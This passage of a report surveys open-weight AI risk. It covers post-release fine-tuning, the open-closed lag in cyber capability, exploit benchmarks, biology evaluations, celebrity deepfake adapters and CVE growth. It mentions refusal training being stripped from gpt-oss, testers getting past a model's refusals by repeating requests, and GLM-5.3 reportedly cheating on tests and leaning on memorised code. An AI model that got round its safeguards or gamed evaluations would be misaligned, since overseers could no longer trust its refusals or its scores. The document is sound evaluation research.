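Only one group has to do the difficult work of improving a released model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. If one of the stronger groups publishes an improved version, ordinary users can download it. The framework is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

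### Cheaper ways to improve a finished model

A model can sometimes be improved with little or no further training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after pre-training and sorts them into five types: giving the model tools, improving the prompt, running it inside a program that organises its work, choosing among several of its answers, and making better data for fine-tuning.

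These techniques help with different tasks, so the researchers compared them by asking how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing $C$ performs as well with the technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a model that took $10 million of computing to train scores 60% on a test, and a better prompt raises this to 70%. If reaching 70% with the old prompt would take a model trained with $50 million of computing, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5:

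| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Running a programming model as an agent | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times higher |
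| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

A gain of 20 on one kind of question doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times as much computation. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's method of training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, had little confidence in any single figure, and didn't know how much the techniques would achieve together.

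Developers now build several of these techniques into models before release. Current models reason step by step and use tools without special prompting, so outsiders can probably gain less from the cheapest methods than they could in 2023. When OpenAI tried several such methods on its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, none raised the model's scores on hacking tests by more than four percentage points. GLM-5.3 suggests that those who can afford much more reinforcement learning can still make large gains.

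### Abilities that a single attempt misses

If post-training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, testers may be able to predict some of its effects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, though it solved only about a quarter of them on a typical single attempt.

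A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt will solve it at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it will usually fail a one-attempt test, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make that rare success common. In a longer run, the same study did find a modest real improvement in reasoning, with accuracy rising from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 more training steps.

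Two other studies suggest that the base model largely determines what post-training can achieve. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning refined reasoning patterns from pre-training, and observed no new ones. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared 18 training runs on two base models. Independent runs on the same base tended to fix the same problems, while the two bases differed in which problems training could fix.

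So testers should give a model many attempts before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability. They could still miss one, because a model that completes a long attack once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of completing it in 64 attempts. The first two studies tested mathematical reasoning, and it is unclear how well their results apply to a large model that trains for months on multi-day engineering tasks.

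### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testers can also do the further training themselves and see how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier open releases mostly came with tests of how often the model refused harmful requests. These tests were of little use for judging what a determined attacker could do, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training.

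Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode safeguards, so people can weaken them without meaning to.

OpenAI's researchers therefore removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They kept these versions private. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget was generous for a model of this size, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training at 2.1 million GPU hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

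The researchers compared the resulting model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They also asked whether it reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned model's score.

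In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Any improvement on professional-level contest problems was small enough to be noise, and o3 did better on every test. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker might manage that many while searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

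OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The test is fairly good evidence of what attackers could do with that model in 2025, since few of them would have had better training methods than OpenAI. But the researchers had only a small set of training examples and fairly simple tools, and they did not try further pre-training. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already have done with those models.

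Extra training can add more to a model's hacking ability than the gpt-oss results suggest. The researchers found that gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. A year later, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on vulnerabilities and on long tasks that require persistence, and its exploitation scores more than doubled. If the training on long tasks produced much of that gain, a developer could make a model better at cyberattacks while only trying to make it a better programmer.

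### Testing for what comes later

Most developers of open-weight models evaluate them without considering whether they could become more dangerous after release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, examined 37 families of models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's core proposals for evaluating such models, and most met none.

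One partial remedy is to act before a model's measured ability reaches the level considered dangerous, which Davidson and colleagues called a safety buffer. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, based on what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights.

It is hard to know how large the buffer should be. Suppose a tester in June 2026 had considered a score of 50% on ExploitBench dangerous and had rejected any model that scored above 25%. GLM-5.2 would have passed with 24.4%, but its successor on the same base scored 54.4% in August. A larger buffer would have caught this, but it would also block many models that never become dangerous.

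The right size also depends on who might do the further training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that testers should state in advance the assumed attacker's skills, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. This makes a result like OpenAI's easier to interpret. It applies to an attacker with a few million dollars and 2025 methods, and becomes less reassuring as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

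Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. OpenAI's researchers relied partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do, but they warned that a series of small steps could eventually reach a dangerous level. If each release were 5% more capable than the last by some measure, ten releases would increase capability by 63%, though no single one would look like a major change.

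Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their tests after any material change to the training data, post-training methods or tools. Z.ai can do this for its own next model, but it acknowledged that it could not control how others modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that even the versions people share openly are hard to check, because there are so many and testing how each responds to further training takes a lot of computing.

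## How soon do dangerous capabilities reach open models?

In tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. This delay matters because a developer's controls on misuse of a closed model achieve much less once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Until then, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this interval the preparation time. Researchers have measured it several times for cyberattacks but only roughly for biological weapons.

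### The UK study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to compare the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models from earlier months.

For the simpler kind, it gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years and 8 for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

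GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. It kept up at all four levels of difficulty, so it wasn't offsetting failures on hard tasks with successes on easy ones. But the top level had only eight tasks, so one extra success changes that level's score by 12.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the test with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, the closed models closest in performance were the same.

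The harder kind of test was a complete attack on a simulated company network. AISI built several of these networks, and the one it describes in detail, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

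On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

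AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill to break into the next machine, or it may fail to stick to a long plan. If planning is the problem, a developer might fix it with general training on long tasks, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.3.

In 2025, AISI's internal tests put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September. The new figure is lower, but it comes from two models, and AISI matched the better one to closed models from February. When GLM-5.2 came out, two much stronger closed models had already been out for two months.

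The open models were also cheaper to use. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open model and its closed match | Open model, per task | Closed model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, but more runs don't help much if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

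Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its prompts or tools to them. But its simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-run company.

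### The US assessment of GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks using a simpler version of the method behind Epoch's general index. It assumes that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every task, and it scales the results so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance of success on a task would have a 64% chance if it scored 100 points higher and a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher.

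CAISI's two current hacking benchmarks show how far GLM-5.2 was behind the closed models already in use:

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack the program. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. CTF-Archive Diamond is a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program to recover hidden text.

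GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, even though its measured lag was only four months. Both figures can be right because closed models improved so much between February and April.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall, but it was only four months behind in hacking. Similarly, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI's narrow hacking tasks put it five months behind. By contrast, Epoch estimated a general lag of four to six months in early 2026 and a longer lag for hacking that October. The evidence doesn't clearly show whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than other abilities.

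### Lyptus Research and Epoch AI

Lyptus Research measured time horizons, as METR does, but on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The longest tasks that the leading model could usually handle grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. Since 2024, this time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months. Lyptus also estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, so at any given date the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

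These results depend heavily on how much compute the model can use. GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. An attacker who gave an open model five times as many tokens might more than make up for its lag, if open models benefit as much from them. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, which suggests that open models sometimes benefit less.

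The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because none of the tasks Lyptus used is long enough to test a ten-hour horizon directly. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists seven collections of tasks, ranging from one-line commands that take seconds to competition problems that take up to 6.8 hours. All of the tasks also have a clear goal and an answer that a program can check, unlike much of a real attack.

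In the newest estimate, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, and that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

We could count that interval back from either of two dates. Counting back from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gives January or February, before the April jump. Counting back from October, when Epoch published the result, gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open model with closed models from six to seven months ago, which suggests counting from October. If so, the lag when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 was only about four to five months, close to what AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2.

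| Estimate | Open model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Several | 291 tasks of known length | 5.7 |
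| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 |

The type of task explains much of the variation. AISI found a longer lag on network attacks than on narrow tasks for both of its models. This matters for judging the danger because a criminal who wants a company's data has to complete the whole attack.

The four organisations' estimates agree fairly well but are not fully independent. The organisations compared a few open models with many of the same closed ones, and both CAISI and Lyptus used a set of competition problems called Cybench. A reasonable summary is that the best open model is four to seven months behind closed models on the day it comes out, and further behind on the longest tasks.

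### Did open models match April's jump on schedule?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn a vulnerability into a building block for an attack, then combine several building blocks into a complete attack. This ability worried Anthropic and was one of its main reasons for giving the model only to selected organisations.

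If the lag is four to seven months, open models would match those two between August and November. AISI warned that its July results did not show whether open models would repeat the jump, which might have depended on methods or computing power that open developers lacked.

Kimi K3 was the first serious candidate. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and soon published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2 but lower than GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored in CAISI's own tests. It did not reach the last milestone, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities.

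On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries seven times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a foothold.

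Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The best comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. On a private Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

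Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that releasing such models is dangerous, so it has an interest in this result. But Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

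| | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) | Leading US models in the July tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 76.2% |
| Complete exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | 20 of 41 on average |

The exact scores for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the leading US models come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Different organisations ran these tests, and their methods affect the scores somewhat. CAISI's separate assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% instead of 24.4%, but a three-point difference doesn't change the overall pattern.

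An open-weight model therefore caught up with Mythos Preview in developing exploits between four and five months after Mythos Preview's release, near the early end of the forecast. GLM-5.3 could also develop exploits outside benchmarks. Anthropic's researchers used it to find unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. With a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, they built an exploit from two known flaws, one of them a recent Chrome vulnerability, using 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 of computing. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build working one-click exploits from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, for six releases at about $1,000 each.

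### Complete attacks

It is less clear whether open models have caught up with April's closed ones at carrying out a whole attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It got in through a vulnerable application, moved between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

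Leading closed models have done much better in Irregular's tests, completing 9 of 10 scenarios in one case and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scores come from separate evaluations with different numbers of scenarios, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. Irregular also noted that closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at the start of that progression, it was about eight months behind closed models on attacks of this kind.

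Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for differences instead of analysing the code, which would not help it find an unknown flaw in the original. Closed models do this too, so memorisation inflates scores on vulnerability tests generally, and its effect on the lag is uncertain.

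In November the testing company Vals got a result more favourable to open models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, describes the test, which used two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals, compared with 81% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get through one company's network to reach another's, with DeepSeek achieving 21 of the 31 goals and OpenAI's model 27.

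Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, so a fixed budget would cover about 6 to 23 DeepSeek attempts for each GPT-6 Sol attempt. Extra attempts have almost no consequences on a simulated network, but on a real one each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

These tests show that the forecast was right for writing exploits. For complete attacks, open models had improved quickly by November, and Kimi K3 had finished one of AISI's networks, but none had proved as reliable as the leading closed models. Even a correct forecast would be only one success, and it would depend mostly on one model, GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had delayed that model until the new year, the lag for exploits would have been about nine months.

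### The closed frontier by December

While open developers were catching up with April's models, closed developers moved further ahead. In the joint UK and US tests, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and the two most reliable completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished the attack by July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On ExploitBench, the leading models wrote complete exploits for about half the vulnerabilities, compared with about one attempt in seven for Mythos Preview.

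In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model for security research that it offered only to selected customers. So when an open model reached Mythos Preview's level, only defenders with the best access already had something better.

At a lag of four to seven months, open models would match July's leading closed models between about November 2026 and February 2027. That may not happen, partly because publishers can choose to limit their models' capabilities. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had removed hacking material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

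K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3, so Moonshot slowed the improvement but didn't stop it. However, the model's lag on general tests, the shortest of 2026 by Raschka's measurement, is now a poor guide to its lag in hacking. The two lags could diverge further if other Chinese companies do the same, but attackers can use the model of any company that doesn't.

### Biology

Nobody has measured the lag in biology as carefully as AISI did for hacking. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in both areas, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that benchmark on it. To measure the lag, testers therefore need closed models with the safeguards turned off,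 like those CAISI used for its hacking tests.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Standard tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, without checking whether the answers were correct, so the results measure willingness to answer rather than knowledge of biology.

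General science tests give some idea of GLM-5.2's knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, whose difficult questions include biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview 92.9% and Opus 4.8 90.9%. The standard errors were about 2 points, so the three were effectively tied. On a harder set of science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. These gaps are much smaller than on ExploitBench, partly because GPQA has become too easy to separate strong models.

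On tests closer to laboratory work, too, many models have such similar scores that the lag is hard to estimate. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to Zhang, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A DeepSeek model that did about as well as gpt-oss had come out in May 2025, less than two months after OpenAI's o3, which would make the lag very short. But a difference of a point or two can change that estimate by months.

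Even a precisely measured lag on biology tests would be a weaker guide to danger than a lag on hacking tests. On ExploitBench, the model writes an exploit, and a computer runs it against real browser code. If the exploit works, the model has done much of what an attacker needs. If it fails, the model can see the error and try again within seconds. In biology, the model answers questions, and a person has to do the physical work. That person needs suitable materials and equipment, may not notice a mistake for days, and may describe it to the model incorrectly.

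Suppose a project has nine steps that depend on knowledge and one that depends on practical skill. If a novice has an 80% chance of completing each knowledge step but only a 10% chance of completing the practical one, the chance of completing the whole project is about 1.3%. If a model raises the chance on each knowledge step to 95%, the total rises nearly fivefold, to 6.3%. But even perfect answers could not raise the total above 10% unless they also helped with the practical step, and a written test provides little evidence of whether they would.

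The result also depends on who uses the model. Automated tests involve no user, and experts who probe a model already have skills that novices lack. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work can measure more of what matters, but they are slow, and few models go through one before newer models replace them.

Testers also have trouble telling when the closed models became dangerous. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. In hacking, researchers can date a capability from the first model that writes a working exploit. Biology has no similar event, so researchers can measure the gap between two models' test scores but don't know when the preparation time began.

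## Has wide availability led to harm?

Open image models have clearly led to harm, because people have used them to make sexual images of real people without consent. The evidence on cyberattacks is less clear. Attackers exploited more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but the public counts don't show which AI models, if any, the attackers used. In biology, the largest trial with novices found no significant benefit from the closed models of mid-2025, but anyone can now download models that do better than those on general tests.

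### Marginal risk

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add beyond harm that would have happened anyway. For example, someone who uses an open model to write a fraudulent email could have written it by hand or asked a closed model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares open models with both closed models and older technology, such as web search.

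Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An analyst specifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the risk, though their conclusions may still be correct.

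The added risk depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. An open model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds almost no risk. If the alternative is a closed model, the added risk depends on how well that model's safeguards work, and they often fail. The framework also leaves out the benefits of release, so it isn't enough to decide whether a developer should publish a model.

### Sexual images made without consent

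People made fake sexual images long before open image models existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that used such older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. With an open image model, someone can train an adapter to depict a particular person and share it with others, who need hardly any skill to use it. Closed services can try to filter out such images.

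*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used public records to count every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. The study treated the tag as a sign of a deepfake model, one meant to produce realistic images of an identifiable person. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 of these variants, and people downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Uploaders had tagged 80% of them as LoRA adapters.

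Hawkins and colleagues judged the purpose of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from their names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women. The researchers found no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined.

Some of the people depicted were not famous. The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants accounted for less than a tenth of the downloads, and one variant depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts uploaded the variants. About half posted only one, and one account posted 975. Together, the accounts earned roughly $1,500 in tips on the site, so tips can't have been much of a motive.

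Better base models seem to have made the problem worse. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped that month. By December people were adding almost 2,400 a month, and 44% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. Uploads were already growing before Flux, so it may not have caused the whole increase. But these adapters only work with an open base model, so the link to open release is more direct here than for any other kind of misuse.

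The number of sexual images made with these variants is harder to estimate. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude". But Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels, and some hinted at the purpose in other ways. The researchers did not generate images to check, for ethical reasons. A person who downloads a variant may make no images with it or thousands, and the study could not cover variants that people exchange privately.

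Surveys that Hawkins and colleagues cite suggest that deepfakes have affected many people. In the United States, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The surveys cover deepfakes made with any software.

Open image models do little to help the victims of image abuse. Many run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop them spreading, but they think websites can and should remove variants made for abuse. Civitai's record suggests that this works when a site tries. It bans photorealistic models of children and blocks attempts to upload models made for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of children there. Overall, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the plausible defences difficult.

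### Criminal use of open models for hacking

Attackers also had automated tools before language models. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have found flaws for many years, and anyone can download the hacking toolkit Metasploit for free. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would still have better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

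Those assumptions are much less secure now that GLM-5.3 can write exploits about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that in June 2026, soon after the release of GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use it. An analyst at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon said that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access to closed models from each other could now build their own.

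This suggests that open models make some crime cheaper, but it falls well short of confirming an attack. Jason Baker, the GuidePoint consultant, added that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use weren't very good. Baker thought most criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but did not yet have the skill.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

If AI were helping attackers a great deal, we would expect them to exploit more software flaws. When someone finds a flaw, an authorised organisation can give it a public identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of the new CVEs to people searching for flaws with AI.

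VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. It added 884 flaws to this list in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). It added 1,363 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which describes the share of flaws exploited as stable at around 1.4%.

A stable share can sound reassuring, but if $N$ is the number of recorded flaws and $p$ is the share that attackers exploit, the number of exploited flaws is

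$$E = pN$$

If the number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 out of 100,000. A company would then have twice as many urgent flaws to defend against.

The share was not actually the same in 2025:

| | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 | 2026 up to 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
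| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | About 35,000 | 100,222 |
| Flaws newly listed as exploited | 884 | 495 | 1,363 |
| Second row divided by the first | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The number of exploited flaws had risen by 54% with almost seven weeks of the year left, while the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled.

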